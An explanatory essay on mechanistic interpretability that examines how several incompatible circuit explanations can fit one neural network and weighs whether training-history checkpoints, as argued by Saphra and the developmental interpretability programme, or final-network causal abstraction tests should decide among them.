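# Using a neural network's training history to decide which mechanism it contains

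## Why one network can have several explanations

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually take one trained network, pick one behaviour, and look for the mechanism behind it, meaning the internal computation that produces the behaviour. In networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, several incompatible ones pass all the tests applied to the same network. This is called non-identifiability, after the statistical term for a model whose parameters the data cannot determine. Papers still tend to refer to "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one. Some researchers hope that the record left by training can help choose among the candidate explanations.

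### Networks, training and circuits

A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest kind, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), units called neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. The weights are the same for every input, but the activations depend on the input.

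Training sets a network's weights, starting from random values. A single number, the loss, measures the network's errors on example data. At each training step, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any step, and researchers can use a series of checkpoints to run the network as it was at earlier points in training. Endpoint evidence comes only from the final trained network, while developmental evidence comes from how the network changed during training.

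Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position. Every component reads from this list and adds its output back to it (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Attention heads move information between positions. A head gives a weight to each position it can see and copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights. MLP blocks transform the information at a single position.

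This additive design lets researchers draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that, according to some researcher, implements a behaviour. The best-known example involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given the sequence A B C A B, it raises the probability of C.

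### Testing an explanation by intervention

A neuron may track a concept without the network using it, so researchers test components by ablation. They remove a component or overwrite its activation, and see how the behaviour changes. The result can depend heavily on the replacement value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%. Overwriting them with their values from other capital questions did almost nothing, because those values hardly varied between questions. The model relied on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

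An interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap to test a proposed algorithm. Take XOR, the logic function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose a researcher proposes that a network computes XOR by computing OR (at least one input is 1) and NAND (the inputs are not both 1), then checking that both are 1. The researcher runs the network on a "source" input, say (0,1), and records the activation of the neuron that supposedly holds OR. The researcher then runs the network on a "base" input, (0,0), with that neuron set to the recorded value. The same swap in the proposed algorithm combines OR = 1 from the source with NAND = 1 from the base, so the algorithm outputs 1, the wrong answer for (0,0). If the network also outputs 1, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the match as a piece of evidence for the hypothesis. Interchange intervention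 accuracy (IIA) is the share of all base–source pairs on which the algorithm and network agree after the swap. XOR has four possible inputs, so an IIA of 1 means agreement on all sixteen pairs.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these single out one explanation. They trained MLPs with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five neurons to compute Boolean functions such as AND and XOR. Because the networks were so small, they could list candidate explanations by computer instead of stopping at the first one that passed.

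The study used the two strategies that researchers use on real models. A circuit-first search looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then interprets the neurons in that part. An algorithm-first search starts from a proposed algorithm, looks for neurons whose activations match its intermediate steps, and tests the match with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

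Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour with zero error. Each circuit had on average 536 valid interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on this network. Both reached a perfect IIA, in 159 distinct locations between them. So the circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm and the algorithm's location were all ambiguous.

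One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. It is a circuit from another XOR network of the same size, with two neurons in the first hidden layer (P and Q), two in the second (R and S), and an output neuron. P's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. To read P as a logic gate, we have to choose a cutoff above which its activation counts as 1. With a cutoff of −0.003, P counts as 1 unless both inputs are 1, which is NAND. With a cutoff of 0.321, P counts as 1 only when both inputs are 0, which is NOR. Q has the same three levels and the same two possible cutoffs.

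Now take P as NAND and Q as NOR. Two ways of reading the rest of the circuit both give XOR:

| Inputs | P (NAND) | Q (NOR) | R: "P implies Q" | Output as the negation of R | S: "P and not Q" | Output as a copy of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both readings pass Méloux and colleagues' test for interpreting a circuit. For every input, converting a neuron's activation to a 0 or 1 gives the same result as converting its incoming activations to 0s and 1s and then applying the gate. But the readings give different accounts of what the network does, because in one the output negates R and S is unused, while in the other the output copies S and R is unused.

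The circuit has 24 valid readings, and half of them swap the roles of P and Q, so that P becomes NOR and Q becomes NAND. Some pairs of readings differ only in the label on an idle neuron. Others differ only in what a gate would do when P is 0 and Q is 1, which never occurs. The large totals therefore overstate the disagreement, but the choice between R and S still matters.

Overwriting R while leaving S alone could help distinguish these explanations, since the output should change if it negates R and stay the same if it copies S. The algorithm-first search uses swaps of this kind, and it leaves far fewer candidates, but still more than one. For the same network, Méloux and colleagues enumerated 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them reached an IIA of 1, in twelve placements altogether. Two of the four, "OR and NAND" and "neither AND nor NOR", are the same formula up to relabelling 0s and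 1s, so they could reasonably be counted as one. The placements are harder to merge, because the OR value can sit in either of two first-layer neurons, and each placement passes every swap.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Training to a lower loss helped little. Below a loss of 0.00001, slightly fewer algorithms fitted, but each had as many placements as before. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt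 that one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

They also allow that having several explanations may not matter. Someone who wants an explanation only to predict or control a network can use any candidate that works. Having several becomes a problem for claims about what the network is really computing.

### Larger models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and check whether it finds the same one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this on five Pythia models, openly released transformers with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (weights). The task was to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of a five-token sequence. Their search algorithm deletes connections one at a time wherever the deletion barely changes the model's output, and they ran it 75 times,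 on samples of common and of rarer tokens. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections found for one type of token turned up in all three searches for that type. Yet a circuit tested on another search's data kept between 99% and 102% of its accuracy. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most types of token recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance, and the attention heads known for copying, including induction heads, were concentrated among the connections common to all types. So non-identifiability does extend to models of this size, but it mostly concerns where the mechanism lies, since the algorithm itself looked the same throughout. Part of the variation is also noise in the search, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies separately as estimation error. Makou and colleagues do not claim to have shown that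 the models contain several independent pathways.

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is less reassuring. The study kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task fixed and varied the analysis settings, using only settings that published implementations already offer. Of the 7,561 analyses that produced a circuit, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers and 44% in its late ones. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and two circuits agreed on which examples they got right hardly more often than chance. However, accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and the circuits that fail about half the time are weak rival explanations.

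In a further experiment, Yavuz tested individual neurons in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two-step questions such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the film's main character, the model usually came to prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. A researcher who had found only one of these subsets might well have reported it as the neurons responsible. Such pairs were much more common when the model had started with low confidence in its answer.

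### What a training record might add

All of these tests examine a network at one moment, but checkpoints saved during training may hold information that the network's accuracy does not reveal. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the smallest set of attention heads sufficient to carry the answer in a language model. Over the second half of training, that number went from two to three and back while accuracy stayed steady. The count depends on a cut-off, so a small drift could have changed it.

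Training history can't help with every network. Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations even in untrained networks, which have no such history, when their random weights happened to compute a logic gate. A trained network's checkpoints may show when each part of a proposed circuit formed and whether that was before or after the behaviour appeared. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of the final network has to fit these facts. But if several explanations pass the tests on the final network, its training history might rule some of them out.

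## The view that an explanation must fit the training history

Some researchers hold that we should not trust an explanation of a trained network until we have checked it against how the network developed during training. The best known is Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training. Her 2023 online essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, takes its title from her mocking name for examining only the final network.

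Saphra compares interpretability to natural history before Darwin. Europeans once believed that a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick was honoured to have such a guest. To see that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird, naturalists had to consider how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. She grants that training isn't literally evolution, but she thinks that researchers who ignore how a network developed will likewise find it "difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". In a later interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapted a line by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the standard training algorithm.

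### Just-so stories

A just-so story explains a trait by the purpose it seems to serve, without evidence of how the trait arose. Saphra thinks research on language models has produced many such stories. For example, a researcher finds a neuron that responds to one kind of input, or an attention head that links verbs to their subjects, and concludes that the network depends on it.

Biology suggests other reasons why such a structure might exist. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost a role it played early in training. Saphra's usual example is the neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of image, which look essential but aren't. The structure may instead be a side effect of training that was never useful, like junk DNA. Or it may have been a step toward something more complex, as light sensing was for the complex eye. Leftovers are plausible in language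 models because the models change so much during training. Early on they behave like n-gram models, which predict the next word from the frequencies of short word sequences, and linguistic patterns appear only later.

Saphra gives one case where training history helps to choose between two explanations. In some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical tree also have similar internal representations. This similarity fits two explanations. The model may group words hierarchically, into phrases and then into larger phrases, or it may only have learned which words tend to occur together, as "football" and "match" do but "uncle" and "football" do not.

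Saphra favours the hierarchical explanation, at least for some models, because of two facts about training. Models encode mostly local information at first, and they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases. The first fact is weak evidence, because a model that tracked only frequent pairs would probably also start with local information. But it is harder to see why familiar phrases would help such a model learn long-distance relations, so the second fact does support the hierarchical explanation.

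### Saphra's scheme for evidence

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra sorted the evidence for a claim about a network in two ways. Evidence can be observational (the researcher only watches), correlational (the researcher compares cases that vary naturally) or causal (the researcher intervenes). Each kind can be atemporal, meaning that it ignores development, or developmental. For networks, atemporal evidence is endpoint evidence. If the claim is that some internal structure supports some behaviour, the six combinations look like this:

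| | Endpoint | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | A trained network has the structure and shows the behaviour | The structure appears during training, and the behaviour appears with it or just after it |
| Correlational | Among many trained networks, those with more of the structure are better at the behaviour | Among many training runs, those that form the structure earlier gain the behaviour earlier |
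| Causal | Removing the structure from a trained network damages the behaviour | Preventing the structure from forming damages the behaviour |

The prinia is an African bird whose eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one mother to the next. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that these markings work like a signature. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in prinia nests, and a prinia that knows its own pattern can spot the foreign egg. European scientists had concluded from looking at eggs that the markings were camouflage.

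Later evidence supported Swynnerton. Atemporal, correlational evidence shows that the eggs of the cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have more individual markings than those of other birds. Nesting birds also have more elaborate eggs in Africa and Australia than in Europe, where brood parasites have a shorter history. Saphra counts this as developmental observation, treating each continent as a checkpoint, though the continents have separate populations rather than stages of one. The strongest evidence is causal. When host species spread to islands without brood parasites, their eggs gradually lost their intricate markings, a change that camouflage does not obviously explain.

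Saphra first applied the scheme to networks in a study of attention heads that track grammatical relations. A comparison of 25 trained models found no significant link between these heads and grammatical ability, but experiments on training did find one.

### How ablation can mislead

Ablating part of a trained network gives causal evidence. Saphra ranks this above observation alone, but she thinks it can mislead in both directions.

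Ablation can make a structure look more important than it is. Suppose an attention head does useful work early in training, and the network later develops a better method that doesn't need the head. By then, other components may have adjusted to the head's output, for instance by cancelling the noise it adds. If a researcher removes the head, those components keep correcting for noise that is no longer there, and performance drops. The researcher then wrongly concludes that the head performs the task. Ablation also puts the network into states that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically regardless of what the removed component does.

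Studying only the trained network can also make a structure look less important than it is. A network may need a structure to reach its final solution and then stop using it, so that ablating it at the end of training has no effect. Saphra compares such a structure to webbing, which lets an animal glide before its descendants have wings.

Of these two errors, the one about the brittle head matters more for choosing between explanations of a final network, because there ablation gives a wrong idea of what the network computes. In the webbing case, ablation correctly shows that the final network doesn't use the structure. The error is to conclude that the structure never mattered, and someone who only wants to know what the network does now can ignore that error.

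Ablation can also understate what a component does in the final network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. They also describe zebra finches, which stop singing properly as soon as experimenters silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it, so the immediate effect partly reflects disruption elsewhere in the brain. Their remedy is for researchers to state which operation a component performs, then predict which downstream quantities should change and which should not. The flaws of ablation are therefore a reason to look for better evidence, but that evidence doesn't have to come from training history.

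### Two clusters of classifiers

Saphra's own example comes from a study she co-authored, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022). The study examined copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

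In one task, Juneja and colleagues had the models decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary test examples, but some did much worse than others on pairs designed to catch models that merely check for shared words. For example, "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat" share their main words, but the second doesn't follow from the first.

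To see how the models were related, Juneja and colleagues compared their weights. Take two models with weights A and B, and mix them as αA + (1 − α)B, with α going from 0 to 1. This traces a straight line between the models. If L is the loss, the height of the barrier between them is the largest value along the line of

L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)],

which is how far the loss of a mixture rises above the corresponding mixture of the two losses. Their measure of distance, the convexity gap, is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Models with small gaps between them sit in the same basin, a region of weights that one can cross in a straight line without the loss rising much.

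The models fell into two clusters. On the ordinary test, the larger cluster averaged 84.4% and the smaller 83.9%, but on the shared-word pairs the larger averaged 30% and the smaller 10%. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored well below the larger cluster's average on these pairs. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the smaller cluster treated sentences as unordered sets of words, while the larger one was sensitive to syntax, though still reliant on heuristics.

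The researchers suspected that training runs had entered separate basins and stayed there. But as Saphra explains in the Gradient essay, the final models were also consistent with a less interesting explanation. The worse cluster might be an early stage that every run passes through. In that case, its members would eventually move to the better cluster, and the only finding would be that some runs were slower than others.

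Checkpoints could distinguish between these accounts. If the clusters were stages of training, models in the worse cluster should be moving towards the better one. Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps between models at three points during fine-tuning. Models near the edge of the worse cluster moved towards the better one, but models near its centre moved closer to the rest of their own cluster. So the slow-runs account was right about some models, but the basins trapped others.

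The test has limits. Juneja and colleagues also ran it on a different task, judging whether two questions on Quora are duplicates. The clusters there differed only slightly on a diagnostic set (scores of 0.436 and 0.424) and more clearly on ordinary questions. The contrast between strategies was striking only on the sentence task. Fine-tuning also lasted only three passes through the data, so a much longer run might have freed some of the trapped models. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters.

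Even so, this is a real case of two accounts that fitted the final models but made different predictions about the checkpoints. Both accounts were about why a group of networks differed, so the result doesn't show that checkpoints can be used to choose between two circuits inside one network.

### The developmental interpretability programme

In July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed a research programme along these lines in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, and credited Saphra with much the same idea. Their programme came out of a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can give the same behaviour. The local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity that the group later used to detect transitions,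 also comes from that theory.

Hoogland and colleagues propose to understand a network by following it through training, one transition at a time. They focus on transitions because researchers have already found many, abrupt changes are easy to spot, and the same transitions may recur across networks, much as every mouse has the same organs in the same arrangement.

They also compare training to the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that lets one treat certain programs as records of the steps that built them. They similarly hope to understand a trained network's underlying "program" partly as a record of its transitions. Saphra's essay uses history to check an explanation, but this proposal goes further and would make the history part of the explanation.

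The proposal depends on a working hypothesis that enough of a network's structure forms in transitions, and Hoogland and colleagues list four ways in which it could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure growing gradually, or too frequent to sort through. They might also be so large that each involves most of the network, or too isolated to add up to an account of the final model. In addition, the theory describes transitions in a probability distribution over all possible weights, but a training run follows a single set of weights. Hoogland and colleagues only conjecture that the abrupt changes seen in training are transitions in the theory's sense.

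By 2025 the group was putting more weight on training data. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data, compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that testing is not enough to show that a network is safe, so researchers need to know how data shapes the structures that form. *Patterning* (2026) builds on this with a method for choosing training data to steer which structures form. One test case is a transformer that classifies strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly, one that checks nesting and one that only counts brackets. Unlike many of Méloux and colleagues' rival explanations, these algorithms give different answers on some new strings, so ordinary tests could tell them apart.

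### Predict, intervene, design

The most recent full statement of the view is *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with Saphra as its last author. It describes models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes". Biderman and colleagues would rather ask why a model developed a behaviour than why it gave a certain output, which is the usual question in interpretability, because an account of the training process applies to every model that the process produces.

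Three abilities have been proposed as signs of progress in understanding training, each harder than the one before. The first is predicting a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is intervening when a run is heading toward a bad result. The third is designing a training procedure that reliably produces the properties researchers want. Prediction already works for loss, which developers can forecast from a model's size and computing budget, but it works less well for other properties. When researchers tried to forecast which passages a model would memorise, partly trained checkpoints of that model were a better guide than smaller, fully trained models, but neither was good enough.

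Biderman and colleagues say that these abilities are necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A researcher could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trying many, without knowing why either works. The three tests apply to theories of training, so they don't directly identify which circuit a particular network contains. They could help identify it only where rival explanations have different implications for training.

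The paper suggests one simple check on methods for explaining a single network, which is to try them on the same network before training. Some popular methods, including sparse autoencoders (which break a network's activations down into features that people can interpret), give plausible results even when the weights are random. When a method does this, its results on the trained network may not reflect anything the network learned.

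### What needs no history

In the Gradient essay, Saphra allows that researchers can establish simple claims from the final network alone, such as that a neuron activates when a certain property is present or that a model still holds some piece of information. Long before Darwin, she writes, people knew what many organs were for: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". With the joke about brains, she warns that a purpose can seem obvious and be wrong.

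She also accepts that watching training can't establish causes, writing that "Causal claims require interventions!" She proposes only that researchers who analyse a final network repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints and see whether their explanation still makes sense. This is easy for open models with published checkpoints, such as Pythia. It is rarely possible for large commercial models because, as she told Quanta Magazine, companies seldom share checkpoints and researchers hardly ever get to compare several training runs.

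Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, combines evidence from training history with evidence from ablation. Trott and a colleague studied how Pythia models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, some attention heads began to attend from "lamb" to the word before it at about the time the model began to separate the senses. Trott points out that this timing doesn't prove the heads were responsible, so the two researchers also ablated them at every checkpoint. Early in training this made no difference, since the model couldn't yet separate the senses. Later it hurt performance more than ablating randomly chosen heads. But the models kept some of the ability, especially the larger ones, where several heads did overlapping work.

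## The case for judging by the final network, and what history can add

The opposing view is that researchers should judge an explanation by the final network alone. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights that another network of the same design reached after a month of training, the two networks would do the same arithmetic on every input and respond in the same way if someone overwrote the same neuron in both. They would therefore contain the same mechanism, even though the randomly generated one has no training history. So a network's weights determine whether a claim about what it computes is true, and researchers can test the claim by intervening on the final network.

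Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the case for judging by the final network in philosophical terms. A network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it, so two networks with the same low-level facts can't differ in any other property. Even untrained networks can compute something simple by luck, such as the logic gate in the networks where Méloux and colleagues found valid explanations.

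### Causal abstraction as the standard

Those who judge by the final network still need a standard for a good explanation, and the most developed one is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note that in one sense we already know every cause of a network's output, because we have all the weights, but nobody can understand a list of weights. They therefore ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network.

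They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables, and an intervention changes one or more of the rules, for example by fixing a variable at 0. To compare the network L with the algorithm H, a researcher needs two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H is an exact description of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

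τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i).

Intervening on the network and translating the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

A small example comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and answer yes if both pairs match or both pairs differ. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two verdicts. Write the objects as a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1. A hand-built network can do the task with two neurons for each pair in its first hidden layer. For the first pair, these compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), which are equal only when the pair matches. Let p be the sum of these two neurons, and let q be the same sum for the second pair, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and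 1 for a differing one. The rest of the network computes

max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q),

which is 0 when the answer is yes and 0.01 when it is no.

Suppose we run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, but replace the values of the first pair's two neurons with those from a run in which that pair was 1, 0. Then p becomes 1, q stays 0, and the output is 0.01, meaning no. The algorithm gives the same answer if we change its first result to "differ" and leave the second at "match". The network and the algorithm also agree on every other swap of this kind, so the test shows that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, even though the network was never trained.

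Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. In a network trained on the same task, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm's steps. Researchers found a match only after they rotated a layer's activations and read each step from a weighted mixture of neurons. Most networks also fall short of exact agreement, so researchers use a graded measure. They choose how often to sample each intervention and how to score the similarity of the two results, then average the scores. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such average.

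In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues also warn against "just-so" stories, but unlike Saphra they mean explanations with no connection to the model's internal workings. They recommend testing explanations with experiments, which they think can be unusually rigorous on neural networks because researchers can measure and change every variable exactly. This weakens the comparison with natural history, because naturalists relied on indirect evidence partly because they couldn't set a bird's neurons to chosen values and observe its behavior.

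In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues are more cautious about how widely the standard applies. If the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they write, "it is hard to imagine how we could demand more". But they think researchers are almost never in that position. Researchers usually want to know what the system will do on inputs they haven't tried, on tasks they have defined only loosely, or after further training. An explanation meant to predict behaviour after further training has to take account of how the system learns.

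This concedes only a little to the developmental view, because how a system learns is separate from what it went through. If the trained network and its accidental twin continue training with the same algorithm on the same data, they will stay identical, as long as any running averages the algorithm keeps are also the same. Researchers can learn from past checkpoints how training tends to change networks of this kind, but the network's own past affects what it learns next only through its current weights and those averages.

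### What a part does and why it is there

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "function", whose meaning philosophers of biology have debated for decades. "The kidney has the function of eliminating waste products from the bloodstream", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, can be read in two ways. On the account Robert Cummins proposed in the 1970s, a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole system. We find this causal-role function by studying the system as it is. Larry Wright proposed instead that a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. On Ruth Millikan's related account, a thing's function is what its ancestors did that explains why copies of them still exist. Philosophers call functions of this historical kind selected-effect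 functions.

The anthology *Nature's Purposes* prints Cummins's paper under the heading "Don't Look Back". Older writers didn't separate what a part does from why it exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the ancient physician Galen used what a part does for the whole organism to explain both its structure and its existence. But a part can have a causal role that doesn't explain why it exists. A nose helps a person see by holding up their glasses, but people don't have noses because noses hold up glasses.

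Both ideas carry over to networks. An induction head's causal-role function might be to raise the probability of a repeated token. This is also its selected-effect function if training strengthened the head because raising that probability lowered the loss. Wright's account fits a training run more easily than Millikan's, since a run has no ancestors or offspring. The accidental twin's heads have the same causal-role functions as the trained network's heads, but no selected-effect functions, because no training put them there. Similarly, Millikan accepted that if an exact double of a person came together by chance, its heart would pump blood, but pumping wouldn't be the heart's function.

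Ayonrinde and Jaburi put mechanistic interpretability on the causal-role side. They define it as the search for explanations that trace, step by step, how a model's internal parts produce its output, and they contrast these with explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, regardless of how the model was trained. This defines the field, but it doesn't decide which questions matter. Someone who wants to stop an unwanted mechanism from appearing in the next model needs to know why it appeared in this one.

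Calling an attention head vestigial is partly a claim about its history. It means that the head does nothing important now, that it once did, and that it remains as a leftover from that time. Ablating the head in the final network can support only the first of these claims. Even if ablation has little effect, the head may never have done anything, or it may matter only on inputs that the researcher didn't try. The same head in an identical network that arose by accident would be just as idle, but it wouldn't be vestigial.

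A researcher can establish the second claim by ablating the head at earlier checkpoints, as Trott did with the Pythia models. The third is harder to establish because it concerns what caused the head to form. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that ablating an induction head in a final model shows that the model's behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that its formation caused the ability to develop.

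### Why finite tests leave room for history

On a middle view between Saphra's and the strict endpoint view, training history is evidence about a network's mechanism, but an explanation can be correct without accounting for that history. If the weights fix the mechanism, then someone who knew the weights and everything that followed from them would learn nothing more about the mechanism from checkpoints. Researchers know the weights but not everything that follows from them. A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could run, so researchers have to draw conclusions from a sample of interventions.

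How large does the sample have to be? He and colleagues worked this out for claims about mechanisms. Suppose the claim is that some set of at most three attention heads carries a model's answer. The cost of establishing it depends on the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. Their quantity D* measures how well an average trial tells the two mechanisms apart when the researcher divides the trials in the best way. If the researcher accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim, then any procedure that is sure to assert it when it is true needs on average at least

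log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α at 0.05, the logarithm is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 means at least 300 trials. For circuits, D* shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold it has to pass. Halving the gap therefore makes the claim about four times as expensive.

If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues built two networks of four units, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, that gave the same outputs with the same probabilities at a particular delay, so experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay could never tell them apart. When the researchers also recorded one unit in the middle, about 17 trials were enough for odds of 20 to 1. With open weights, though, researchers already have access to every unit, so checkpoints can save them work in finding the final network's mechanism but can't provide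 any information about it that isn't already in the weights.

Experiments by He and colleagues show how easily ordinary tests go wrong. They compared GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with five models of the same design that another group had trained from different random seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All six were right at least 98.9% of the time. To switch the answer in more than 90% of cases, the researchers had to swap the outputs of three attention heads in GPT-2 small but only two in each of the others. Researchers usually check such claims by estimating success rates on a fixed batch of prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

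Their own procedure keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough. They applied it to seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Researchers can therefore test claims of this kind on the final weights with a modest amount of computation and without the checkpoints. Showing that no smaller set would do takes more computation, because it means ruling out every rival. Ruling out all pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions, and there are far more sets of three. A researcher who claims to have found *the* circuit is claiming that no smaller set would do, so evidence that takes less computation would help most here.

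Their procedure can also use training history. Before testing a candidate set of heads, the researcher gives it a weight, and sets with lower weights take more interventions to certify. The weights can come from any source without affecting the guarantee against false claims, as long as the researcher sets them before collecting the evidence. He and colleagues weighted candidates by the order in which a search of the final model had found them. Weighting every possible set equally would have required 3.4 times as many interventions in the median case. A researcher with checkpoints could give the highest weights to heads that formed just as the behaviour appeared. If that guess was wrong, the researcher would lose time but would be no more likely to certify a false claim.

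### When several explanations are all true

In the cases so far, at most one candidate was right, but sometimes several are. In the XOR network, for example, either of two neurons passed every swap as the location of OR. Suppose checkpoints showed that one neuron took on the pattern at step 1,000 and the other at step 5,000. This wouldn't make the first neuron the real location, because the final network responds correctly to swaps in both. To choose the first, a researcher would have to add and defend a rule, such as that a mechanism is located wherever it formed earliest.

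Causal abstraction rules out very few explanations unless researchers limit how they may translate between network and algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such limits, every algorithm for a task counts as a description of any network that solves the task, is large enough and has layers that roughly preserve information. The theorem guarantees that suitable translations exist, but Sutter and colleagues struggled to find them in experiments. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss the theorem at length.

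A variation on the two-pair task gives an example of such a translation. Suppose a circuit checks the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four objects, without ever checking the second pair on its own. Because the answer is yes exactly when the two verdicts agree, researchers can work out the second verdict by comparing the first verdict with the final answer. On that reading, the circuit implements the pair-by-pair algorithm if researchers may change how it computes its answer as well as overwrite values, though many people would consider this cheating.

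Geiger and colleagues accept that such a circuit implements the algorithm, because the strange translation still lets a researcher predict and control it perfectly. But they think such an implementation may lack explanatory value. They suggest judging an explanation by whether it helps to predict behaviour on new cases. If a child who compares shapes and faces uses the pair-by-pair algorithm, the child should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. An explanation that relies on a contrived translation gives little reason to expect this. In practice, many researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, partly because later parts of a network can easily read information stored that way.

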